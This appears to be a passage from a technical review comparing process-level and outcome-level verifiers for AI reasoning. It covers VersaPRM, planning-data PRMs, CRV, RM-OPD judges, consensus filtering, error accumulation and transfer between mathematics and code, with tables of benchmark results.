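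All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where a solution ends in a letter. Computer science is one of the categories, but VersaPRM never had to decide whether a program meets its specification. Most of the solutions came from a small model released in 2024. The pattern was similar with solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The team also tested solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, but only on law, where VersaPRM still improved slightly on majority voting. The tests measure only which answer the vote selects, so they don't show how often VersaPRM finds the faulty step.

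### Adding planning problems to mathematics

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, tested verifiers on marked errors outside mathematics. They describe VersaPRM's labels as potentially error-prone and propose labelling by rule instead. Their data comes from planning problems, such as rearranging a stack of blocks or moving parcels between cities, written in a formal language called PDDL. A program proposes moves at each point, and a planner that always finds a shortest solution rates each move.

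| Move | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, such as lifting a block with another on top | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

Templates turn each move into an English sentence. The dataset has nearly a million steps from 14,714 problems. Pisano and Navigli trained pairs of verifiers, one on existing mathematics labels alone and the other on the same labels plus the planning data. They tested every verifier on ProcessBench and MR-Ben, where the verifier has to find the first wrong step in solutions from several subjects. The figures are F1 scores, calculated as in ProcessBench.

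| Base model and mathematics labels | Planning data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, mathematics | MR-Ben, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, human | No | 60.6 | 47.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, human | Yes | 62.9 | 53.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, human | No | 46.9 | 39.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, human | Yes | 49.3 | 44.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Math-Shepherd | No | 30.4 | 25.8 | 4.6 |
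| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Math-Shepherd | Yes | 44.0 | 43.2 | 18.4 |

The planning data raised every average in the table. The Llama verifier's score in medicine rose from 24.0 to 35.5, although none of the added problems involve medicine. In a review of 100 cases, Pisano and Navigli also found that the planning data made verifiers better at catching unjustified assumptions and wrongly set-up problems. They suggest that judging whether a move's preconditions hold teaches a habit of checking that carries over to prose. Scores outside mathematics are still low, with the best verifier in the table reaching only 35.7.

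The verifiers with planning data trained on far more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety as the equal-size experiment does. In the Math-Shepherd pair, part of the gain also comes from flagging errors more readily. On Omni-MATH, adding planning data raised the share of errors that the verifier located from 4.0% to 13.6%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it passed from 96.7% to 79.7%.

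The ProcessBench averages also combine gains on easy problems with some losses on harder ones. Both verifiers with human labels improved on school arithmetic, by 7 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. On the two sets of competition problems, though, adding planning data lowered the F1 score in three of four comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.3 points, and in all four the verifier passed fewer sound solutions. This may be partly because the planning data gives a legal move that has to be undone a score of only 0.5, whereas a valid but roundabout step in a proof still counts as correct. Hard problems probably produce more roundabout steps, but nobody has tested whether the extra false alarms occur on those steps.

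### Reading errors from the model's computation

Adding a domain can therefore lower a verifier's scores in the domain it started with, as also happened in the FoVer ablation on tasks close to its training data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, mainly at Meta, 2026) compares specialists with a shared verifier using a system called CRV (Circuit-based Reasoning Verification). CRV judges each reasoning step from the internal activity of the model that wrote it, Llama 3.1 8B, without reading the reasoning itself.

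The first stage makes that activity easier to interpret. Each layer of the model contains an MLP, a block whose activity is spread over thousands of numbers with no clear individual meaning. The team trained a substitute called a transcoder for each block, which imitates the block's output using at most 128 active features out of 131,072. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as multiplication.

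After each reasoning step, a program traces the model's output back to the words and features that influenced it most. It builds a graph in which words, features and outputs are points and influences are links. CRV summarises the graph with statistics, including the number of active features, their average strength and how densely they are linked. A classifier made of many small decision trees then uses these statistics to estimate whether the step is wrong.

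In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 when it should have added the other 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it reached the right answer, 147. Such an error may leave no similar trace in a task without multiplication, which is one reason to doubt that CRV would transfer.

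Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions (made of "true", "false" and logical operators), arithmetic expressions, and word problems from GSM8K. For the first two, they kept a label only when a language model and a program gave the same one. For GSM8K, they used a language model's labels and reviewed some by hand. The table gives AUROC. The untrained baseline is the best of several simple scores that need no labelled steps, such as the model's confidence in its own output.

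| Test problems | Untrained baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.81 | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 |

Classifiers trained on one task did poorly on the others. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, below the untrained baseline. Two of the six transfers scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks recovered most of the lost accuracy. It scored within 2 points of the classifier trained only on arithmetic and half a point above the one trained only on GSM8K, but nearly 11 points below the one trained only on the Boolean task.

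Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave distinct but compatible patterns, so one classifier can learn them all, and that GSM8K may even benefit from the other two tasks. They cite the arithmetic and GSM8K results but don't discuss the Boolean result, which is the clearest evidence against their conclusion. The half-point lead on GSM8K is too small to support a claim of transfer, because the GSM8K data contains only about 580 wrong steps in total and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

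The Boolean gap is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, about 250 in total and 50 in the test set, which gives each Boolean score a standard error of roughly 4 points. The choice of classifier can also change the scores by as much as the choice of training data. A random forest, a different tree-based classifier, scored 61.71 when trained on the Boolean data alone, lower than the combined classifier. A logistic regression trained on GSM8K alone scored 73.8, higher than the combined classifier.

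Boolean errors were also rare in the combined training data, which had roughly seven times as many arithmetic errors. The classifier may have fit the Boolean errors poorly for that reason alone, and giving each task equal weight would test this. The same statistics may also indicate an error in one task and a sound step in another. CRV's classifier does not take the text as input, so adding a tag that names the task would test this second explanation.

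Even a clear result would be hard to generalise, because all three tasks are short calculations and all the steps come from one 8-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether the patterns would hold in larger models or other architectures. They also describe CRV as a research instrument that takes too much computation for routine checking. Its poor transfer may reflect how Llama 3.1 8B carries out different calculations, which need not affect how well a verifier can judge written reasoning in several domains.

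### Training one judge on mathematics, code and safety

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, varied the mix of training subjects for models that do read text. These models, called judges, compare two responses to the same request, write a critique and pick the better one. The training data has about 25,000 pairs of responses each for mathematics, code and safety, where safety means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded each judge for picking the right response. All the judges in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and each figure is an average over four benchmarks.

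| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| A separate specialist for each column | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 |
| Mathematics only | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| All three | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |
| All three, guided by the specialists | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 |

Adding code to mathematics slightly improved the judge in both. Adding safety then lowered its mathematics score by about 3 points, and the judge trained on all three ended up below each of the specialists. Su and colleagues attribute the losses partly to conflicting updates. In their notation, g_d is the gradient for domain d, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would increase its error there most steeply. One training step of size η, with weight λ_d on each domain, changes the error in domain e by approximately

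−η × [λ_e × |g_e|² + Σ λ_d × (g_e · g_d)]

where the sum runs over the other domains. The first term is the domain's own progress. The products in the second term are positive if two domains pull the parameters in similar directions and negative if they pull in opposite ones. Suppose there are two parameters and equal weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for mathematics and (−0.5, 1) for safety. The product is −0.5, so safety cancels half of the progress in mathematics. With (−2, 1) for safety, the product is −2 and the error in mathematics rises.

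The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't measure the gradients. The table includes two judges trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the specialist and the one in the third row, and their mathematics scores differ by 3 points. The two runs may have differed in length or settings, but whatever the cause, the gap is as large as the loss attributed to adding safety, so a single run of each mixture can't establish the size of the interference.

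The last row shows that one judge can perform nearly as well as three specialists. To train this version, the judge writes a critique, and the specialist for the relevant domain scores each word by how likely the specialist would have been to write it at that point. The judge therefore gets feedback on its whole critique, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it feedback only on whether its final choice was right. The specialists are also given written criteria for their domains, such as testing code on edge cases. The judge has to learn to apply these criteria without seeing them.

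Although each domain had the same number of examples, mathematics had more influence on training because its critiques were longer. They made up 63% of the generated text, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Without a correction for this imbalance, the guided judge scored 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, while its mathematics score barely changed. Some apparent conflict between domains may therefore result from how much each one counts in training, which is also a possible cause of CRV's Boolean gap.

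Su and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a second base model. The averages below cover 16 test sets in the three domains.

| Base model | Three specialists | One judge, plain mixture | One judge, guided by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.11 | 72.72 | 76.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.41 | 71.45 | 75.41 |

Training on the plain mixture lowered the score by 2.4 points with one base model and 6.0 with the other. Guidance from the specialists eliminated the loss in the first case and about two thirds of it in the second. This guidance requires training all three specialists first, so it saves effort in using the judge but not in building it.

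Choosing the better of two responses is easier than finding a faulty step, and the mathematics criteria require the specialists to decide by the final answer. Safety also concerns conduct more than truth, so the conflict between safety and mathematics may not be very informative about factual claims. The more relevant result for auditing reasoning is that adding code did not make the judging of mathematics worse.

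The method also assumes that every training example belongs to one domain. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an example spanning several domains would get feedback from only one specialist. The judge could therefore learn to miss the same errors that separate checkers miss on mixed tasks, such as the road-layout one.

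## Choosing between step scores and whole-answer verdicts

VersaPRM scores individual steps, while the judges in *RM-OPD* compare whole responses. Both studies kept the form of the verdict fixed and varied the training subjects. Lee and colleagues instead trained all four kinds of verifier on VersaPRM's questions, solutions and labels. The generative outcome verifier did best, and step scores lost the advantage they have in mathematics.

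### Four verifiers from the same solutions

The discriminative outcome verifier takes a question and a solution, together called x, and outputs a probability f(x) that the solution is correct. Its training loss is −log f(x) for a correct solution and −log(1 − f(x)) for an incorrect one. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it isn't.

The discriminative process verifier applies the same loss, ℓ, to every step, reading only the text up to that step:

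loss = (1/T′) × Σ ℓ(score of step t, label of step t), for t from 1 to T′

Here T′ is the first wrong step, or the last step if none is wrong. A solution's score is its lowest step score.

The two generative verifiers learn to imitate written checks. If a check consists of the tokens v₁ to v_L, the loss is

loss = (1/L) × Σ −log p(v_i | x, the check so far)

The outcome verifier ends its check with a "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is correct. For the process verifier, Lee and colleagues used the format of Khalifa and colleagues, in which the check stops at the first step marked "incorrect", if any, and then gives a "Yes" or "No" for the solution. Both verifiers write several checks of the same solution (10 in the multi-subject tests), and the score is the average of P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) at the end of each check. The generative process verifier therefore has no step scores to combine,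 but a mistaken verdict on one step still affects its score because "No" always followed an "incorrect" in training.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote four checks of each solution for the verifiers to imitate. QwQ-32B makes mistakes, so the team applied consensus filtering, which keeps a check only if its verdict matches the existing label. Only the final verdict had to match for the outcome verifier, while every step verdict up to the first wrong step had to match for the process verifier. This left 171,780 checks for the outcome verifier and 94,156 for the process verifier.

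The team also trained all four verifiers on the human mathematics labels that Lightman and colleagues released. In that data, a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct, whereas in the multi-subject data it only had to end in the right answer letter.

### What changed outside mathematics

In mathematics, the results mostly agreed with earlier work. The discriminative process verifier beat the discriminative outcome verifier in best-of-N selection on GSM8K and MATH, and the smaller of two outcome verifiers did worse than majority voting. The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative outcome verifier was slightly ahead of the generative process verifier, even with human step labels.

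The next table gives best-of-16 accuracy on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, using solutions from five models. All verifiers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The averages in the last two rows are simple means over the five models.

| Solutions from | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
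| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average, best-of-16 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Average, best-of-4 | 56.4 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 60.9 |

The generative outcome verifier performed best with every source of solutions, with an average lead of 3.6 points at best-of-16. Lee and colleagues found no subject in which it did notably worse than the other verifiers. The pattern also held for verifiers built on two 8-billion-parameter models, and changing the training settings of the process verifiers made little difference.

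Lee and colleagues call the generative process verifier "not competitive", which is fair when it is compared with the generative outcome verifier. It also trailed both discriminative verifiers when choosing among four solutions. With 16, however, it matched them on average and beat them on solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama, so it is better described as a much slower way to get the same accuracy. On the team's hardware, scoring a solution took 0.031 seconds with the generative process verifier, 0.057 seconds with the generative outcome verifier and 0.0005 seconds with either discriminative verifier.

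The team then used the MMLU-Pro verifiers, without further training, on three specialised tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome verifier was again the best. On MedQA (medical exams) and LEXam (law exams), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative outcome verifier beat the generative process verifier on SmolLM3's solutions, and the two were about equal on Gemma's. The medical and legal results cover only these two models' solutions because the team left out the other three models, which answered too badly.

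Another experiment compared verifiers trained on all 14 subjects with verifiers trained only on the subject of the test. With single-subject training, the discriminative verifiers were much less accurate, while the generative ones lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. Mixing subjects also added training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. The results still suggest that discriminative verifiers benefit more from shared training, while generative ones can rely more on knowledge already in their base models.

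All of these tests measure whether the chosen answer is right. The outcome verifiers trained on that label, whereas the process verifiers trained on labels that also count a step as bad if it is irrelevant or hard to check. Part of the outcome verifiers' advantage may therefore come from the choice of test. Nobody has compared how well the four forms locate errors in law or biology, which would require data from those subjects with the errors marked.

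### How small step errors add up

Suppose a process verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. A correct solution of T steps passes only if every step passes, so the probability that it passes is 0.98^T.

| Steps | Chance that a correct solution passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

An outcome verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions, whatever their length, rejects fewer of them than the process verifier once solutions have six or more steps. To match it at 50 steps, the process verifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per step. In best-of-N selection, the harm from false alarms depends on how the candidates differ in length, since a long correct solution can lose to a short wrong one whose error the verifier missed. A real verifier's mistakes are also not independent. If it tends to flag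 rounding as an error, its false alarms will cluster in solutions that round, and more of the other correct solutions will pass than the table suggests.

Solutions that correct themselves cause a related problem. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 6 and writes three steps (an invented example).

1. 17 × 6 = 96.
2. Check: 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the product is 102, not 96.
3. The answer is 102.

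A good process verifier might score these steps 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. The lowest score, 0.05, ranks the solution below almost any other. A generative process verifier stops at step 1 and answers "No" without reaching the correction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes this rule in its definitions. Each label covers all the steps so far instead of just the current one, so every label after an error is also "wrong".

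*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the penalty on solutions that all had correct final answers, some with no errors and others with errors that the model later corrected. The figures are the share of solutions that each published process verifier accepted.

| Verifier | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
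| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a language model label every step, including those after an error. A step counts as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels reached a step-level F1 of 82.8 on their test set, compared with 76.8 for the best of five other verifiers. With these labels, the solution to 17 × 6 would still score low if judged by its minimum step score, because step 1 is still wrong. Yang and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the final step, so a solution that corrects an early error can still rank well.

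Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in the 15.3% of ProcessBench cases where the solution contains a wrong step but ends in the right answer. Process verifiers did especially badly on these cases, and the larger verifiers did worse than the smaller ones. But Lee and colleagues treat all of these solutions as recoveries, and some may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Since every answer in this group is right, a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. An overseer trying to catch bad arguments would want many of these solutions flagged.

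The outcome verifiers' scores on this group fell sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the verifiers use the reasoning and had not simply memorised the answers.

### What the theorem assumes

Lee and colleagues also prove that a process verifier's error grows with length. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The probability that the whole solution is correct is then the product of the u_t, and the verifier's estimate is the product of its own step scores. On a logarithmic scale, products become sums, so the total error Δ is the sum of the errors on the steps. The theorem gives a lower bound on its average square:

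average of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the smallest average variance of the step errors. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer errors is at least −ρ, which limits how much they can cancel. The bound requires σ² to be larger than 2kρ. If σ² is 0.04, k is 1 and ρ is 0.005, the bound is 0.3 at 10 steps and 1.5 at 50, so the typical error is at least a factor of 1.7 at 10 steps and 3.4 at 50. A generative process verifier that writes a single check adds random variation at every step, which raises the bound.

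For outcome verifiers, the theorem gives an upper bound of V + B, where V limits the variance of the error and B is the average squared bias. This bound can grow with length, although Lee and colleagues say it doesn't depend on it, because they assume only that V is independent of length and their conditions allow B to grow. A verifier that reads 50 steps before giving one verdict may well make more mistakes than one that reads five. Much of the contrast between step scores and whole-answer verdicts therefore comes from what the theorem assumes.

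The theorem differs from the experiments in two other ways. It assumes that if the final step is correct, the earlier steps are too, which excludes the self-correcting solutions. It also multiplies the step scores, while the discriminative verifier in the experiments took their minimum.

The experiments give mixed support. On MMLU-Pro, both process verifiers got worse relative to the outcome verifiers as solutions became longer. The team also correlated each verifier's gain over majority voting in each subject with the subject's average solution length. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative process verifier, −0.06 for the discriminative one, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the outcome verifiers. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the generative process verifier's correlation is significant.

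Comparing ways of combining step scores also tests whether accumulated false alarms are the discriminative process verifier's main weakness. If they were, using only the last step's score should help, because only one score could be wrong, and averaging should help, because one false alarm barely moves the mean of 20 scores. In best-of-16 selection, using the minimum score beat both alternatives with all five sources of solutions, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Accumulated errors may still explain failures on very long solutions, but they probably aren't what limits this verifier on MMLU-Pro.

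### Noisy labels and discarded checks

The other proposed cause is noise in the training labels. Zeng and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of VersaPRM's labels are right. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in mathematics and retraining the process verifiers. The discriminative verifier was very sensitive to the flips, while the generative one was much less so. Noise can therefore help explain why the discriminative process verifier lost its lead outside mathematics, but it doesn't directly explain the generative one's results.

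Lee and colleagues attribute this to consensus filtering. Suppose QwQ-32B agrees with each step label 95% of the time. The process filter then keeps its check of a correct 5-step solution 77% of the time, but keeps its check of a correct 30-step solution only 21% of the time. As a result, the process verifier trains mostly on short solutions, whereas the outcome filter compares only one verdict, however long the solution is.

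The measurements fit this account. The outcome filter kept 51.1% of the checks, while the process filter kept 28.0% overall and only 13.5% in engineering. The team measured the resulting shift in solution length by the Wasserstein distance, the average change in length needed to make the training solutions match the test solutions. This distance was 0.2 steps before filtering, 0.5 with the outcome filter and 3.1 with the process filter, which raised it to 12.7 in engineering. Subjects with a larger shift tended to gain less from the generative process verifier (a correlation of −0.63).

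The team then tried to repair the data by relaxing the filter, so that it kept a check of a wrong solution if the check found any error, even one in a different place from the labelled error. Separately, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to relabel the steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The accuracy figures are for best-of-16 selection from Llama 3.1 8B's solutions.

| Generative process verifier | Checks kept | Shift in length | Accuracy |
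|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 3.1 | 64.3 |
| Relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| New labels | 44.0% | 3.3 | 64.8 |

The generative outcome verifier scored 70.0 in the same comparison. The relaxed filter removed a third of the shift and kept over 60% more checks, but closed only about a tenth of the gap. If the shift were the main cause, the improvement should have been larger, although the remaining two steps could still matter. The new labels helped the discriminative process verifier slightly more, and it gained a point.

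### Would clean labels or a stronger model help?

Gemini's labels may have contained errors, so this experiment doesn't settle what accurate step labels would do. The mathematics results, which used human labels, come closer. There, the discriminative process verifier beat its outcome counterpart, and the generative process verifier nearly matched the generative outcome verifier. Accurate labels would probably recover some of the performance that process verifiers lost in other subjects, but there is no evidence that they would put step-by-step verdicts ahead of a generative outcome verifier. As a cheaper alternative, *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shifts a process verifier's training from subject knowledge towards the coherence between steps, though such a verifier could still pass a coherent argument built on a false fact.

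*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives some support for step scores outside ordinary mathematics. It tests verifiers of autoformalization, the translation of ordinary statements into formal logic. On the familiar data, discriminative process and outcome verifiers had almost the same AUROC, 75.6% and 76.2%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the process verifier averaged 69% and the outcome verifier 54%, close to guessing. The paper's best generative verifier averaged 85%. Which discriminative form scores higher therefore varies, but a generative verifier again scored highest.

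The strength of the base model matters more for locating errors. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) used reasoning models as process verifiers with no extra training. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B scored an F1 of 74.5 when it checked a whole solution at once and 79.3 when it checked each step in a separate call. A majority vote over repeated step checks raised this to 82.0. The best trained process verifier in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

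Being better at solving problems does not guarantee being better at judging reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had a model trained by reinforcement learning in several domains judge its own answers. Its average score fell from 73.9 when given only the final answer to 58.1 when given the full reasoning. Most of the drop came from instruction-following tasks (80.5 to 27.5), while the score on code rose from 72.3 to 76.1.

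Lee and colleagues trained all their verifiers with supervised learning, using correctness labels for the discriminative ones and written checks for the generative ones. They did not use reinforcement learning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a verifier that writes a check, then labels every step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and the step labels never affect it. The verifier writes several checks for each solution, and training makes the ones with the right verdict more likely. If checking steps carefully leads to better verdicts, it should become more common.

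The table gives F1 on ProcessBench. The two trained versions saw only 3,200 solutions.

| Verifier | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues' method | Whole solution | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Fan and colleagues' method | Whole solution | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps, from sampling and a stronger model | 78.3 |
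| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None specific to verification | 79.4 |

Fan and colleagues found that training raised the Instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it output only labels. However, better error-finding hardly changed how well a model selected answers. The Thinking model's F1 rose by 25 points, while its best-of-8 accuracy went from 72.8 to 73.3.

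Fan and colleagues also work out when the method should succeed. Their bound, measured in bits, is

information about the steps in the check ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the solution is right, R is the model's internal reading of it before the check, Y is the true step labels, and e is the error rate of the final verdict. H measures uncertainty. The check must contain a lot of information about the steps if the outcome was hard to predict from R, the verdict is usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. Suppose half the solutions are right and R contains no information about which ones, so the first term is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps still leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the check must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

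The last condition holds less reliably outside mathematics. A multiple-choice answer can be right by luck, and an AI agent can fail a task by leaving something out, even if no single step is wrong. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the method improved the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The bound also applies to information in the written check, which the step labels may not express correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept getting better at the final verdict while its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the mistake.

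A strong reasoning model can supply much of what step labels were meant to teach, at least in mathematics, but nobody has tried this training on all 14 subjects. Step labels are also still needed, since *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a verifier trained on automatic pseudo-labels and concludes that annotated steps remain particularly important for finding errors.

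### When the verdict doesn't say where

If an outcome verifier rejects a 50-step solution, the overseer still has to find the mistake. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes two case studies in which the outcome verifier's scores after each step fluctuated with little relation to where the error was, so a sudden drop was not a reliable sign of the mistake. Fan and colleagues tested two more developed methods that derive step scores from whole-solution labels, without written checks. Even with 197,000 training solutions, their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 45.3 and 41.5.

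A generative outcome verifier writes an explanation that may name the faulty step. But consensus filtering keeps any check with the right final verdict, even if it rejects a wrong solution for an imaginary error. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the explanations identify the right step, so an overseer should not assume they do.

Another option is to use both kinds of verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* averages step-based and whole-solution scores with equal weight, which improved best-of-N selection on a mixture of mathematics, code and science. The step-based verdicts rejected more correct solutions than the whole-solution verdicts did, but when every step passed, the answer was usually right, with false-positive rates of 3.8% and 3.5% for the two models reported.

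To save computation, an overseer could run the outcome verifier on every solution and the process verifier only on the rejected ones, to locate their errors. This would work for solutions with wrong answers. But a solution that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument would probably pass the outcome verifier, so the process verifier would never check it.

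## Carrying verification between mathematics and code

Mathematics and code are well suited to testing transfer because correct verdicts are easy to obtain in both, from an answer key or a set of tests. Su and colleagues' mathematics-only judge achieved about half the gain on code that a code specialist did, but it only had to pick the better of two responses. Other studies have tested verifiers across the two domains in harder settings, but most measured transfer less directly.

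### A mathematics verifier reads programs

Khalifa and colleagues trained their generative process verifier, ThinkPRM, on only 1,000 written checks of mathematics solutions, which remained after consensus filtering against human step labels and covered about 8,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a discriminative process verifier from the same base model on the full collection of 712,000 step labels.

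Both verifiers then chose among solutions to 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 86 doctoral-level physics questions. ThinkPRM led by 4.5 percentage points on code (about nine problems) and 8 points on physics (about seven questions). In physics, the discriminative verifier's accuracy dropped substantially when it had 32 solutions to choose from. A published discriminative verifier with far more mathematics training also performed poorly on code.

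The results suggest that written checking transfers to a new domain better than direct scoring, but they don't show how much the mathematics training contributed. The base model could already program, and the reported margins compare the trained model with the discriminative verifier, not with the same model before training. On mathematics, the untrained models often repeated themselves endlessly, or solved the problem themselves without giving a usable verdict. Training fixed most of this, and the smallest model gained more than 70 points of F1 on the hardest parts of ProcessBench. Learning to finish a check and state a verdict would help in any domain, even if no skill at spotting errors had transferred.

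### Better checking or better solving?

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of General-Verifier, trained models to check their own work while solving a problem. The model writes a solution and then a check that ends in a verdict. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and tries again if it is "incorrect". One version, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first imitated 3,111 examples of this pattern and then went through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. All the training problems were in mathematics.

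The team also tested this version on other subjects. CRUXEval has questions about what short Python functions do, FOLIO has questions about whether a conclusion follows from statements in English, and StrategyQA has yes/no questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right. The last two rows are for models that other teams built from the same base.

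| Model | CRUXEval | FOLIO | StrategyQA | MMLU-Pro, science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.8 | 37.9 | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| S²R, imitation only | 48.0 | 58.1 | 88.7 | 49.8 |
| S²R, imitation and reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 28.0 | 61.6 | 81.2 | 44.7 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 50.0 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 53.7 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that self-checking is a general thinking skill. But final answers can improve because the model checks better or because it solves better in the first place. Let a be the share of first attempts that are right, and l the share of those that the model wrongly abandons and ends up getting wrong. Let r be the share of wrong attempts that it catches, and c the chance that a second attempt at one of these succeeds. With one retry,

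final accuracy = a × (1 − l) + (1 − a) × r × c

Suppose a is 40%, l is 5%, r is 50% and c is 40%. The final accuracy is 38% + 12%, or 50%. A model that never checked its work but got half of its first attempts right would also score 50%.

Other training can produce similar scores. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME nearly matched S²R on CRUXEval, and the instruction-tuned model equalled it on FOLIO. The starting model had no instruction tuning, so part of its gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. S²R's lead on StrategyQA is harder to explain this way, but it too could reflect better first attempts.

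In S²R, Ma and colleagues measured how accurate the checks were only on mathematics. They compared having the model solve the problem again and compare answers with having it examine the given answer without solving the problem again. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it accepted 91.2% of right first answers and caught 56.7% of wrong ones; when it had to examine the given answer, it accepted 82.8% and caught 68.0%. The team chose the second method for training because it was less biased towards accepting answers. A code verifier could similarly write its own program for comparison or examine the one it was given, but S²R doesn't report these figures for code.

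### A code critic reads other answers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested transfer in the other direction. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes passages from an answer and comments on their problems. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT's comment was that a directory with a similar name would also pass.

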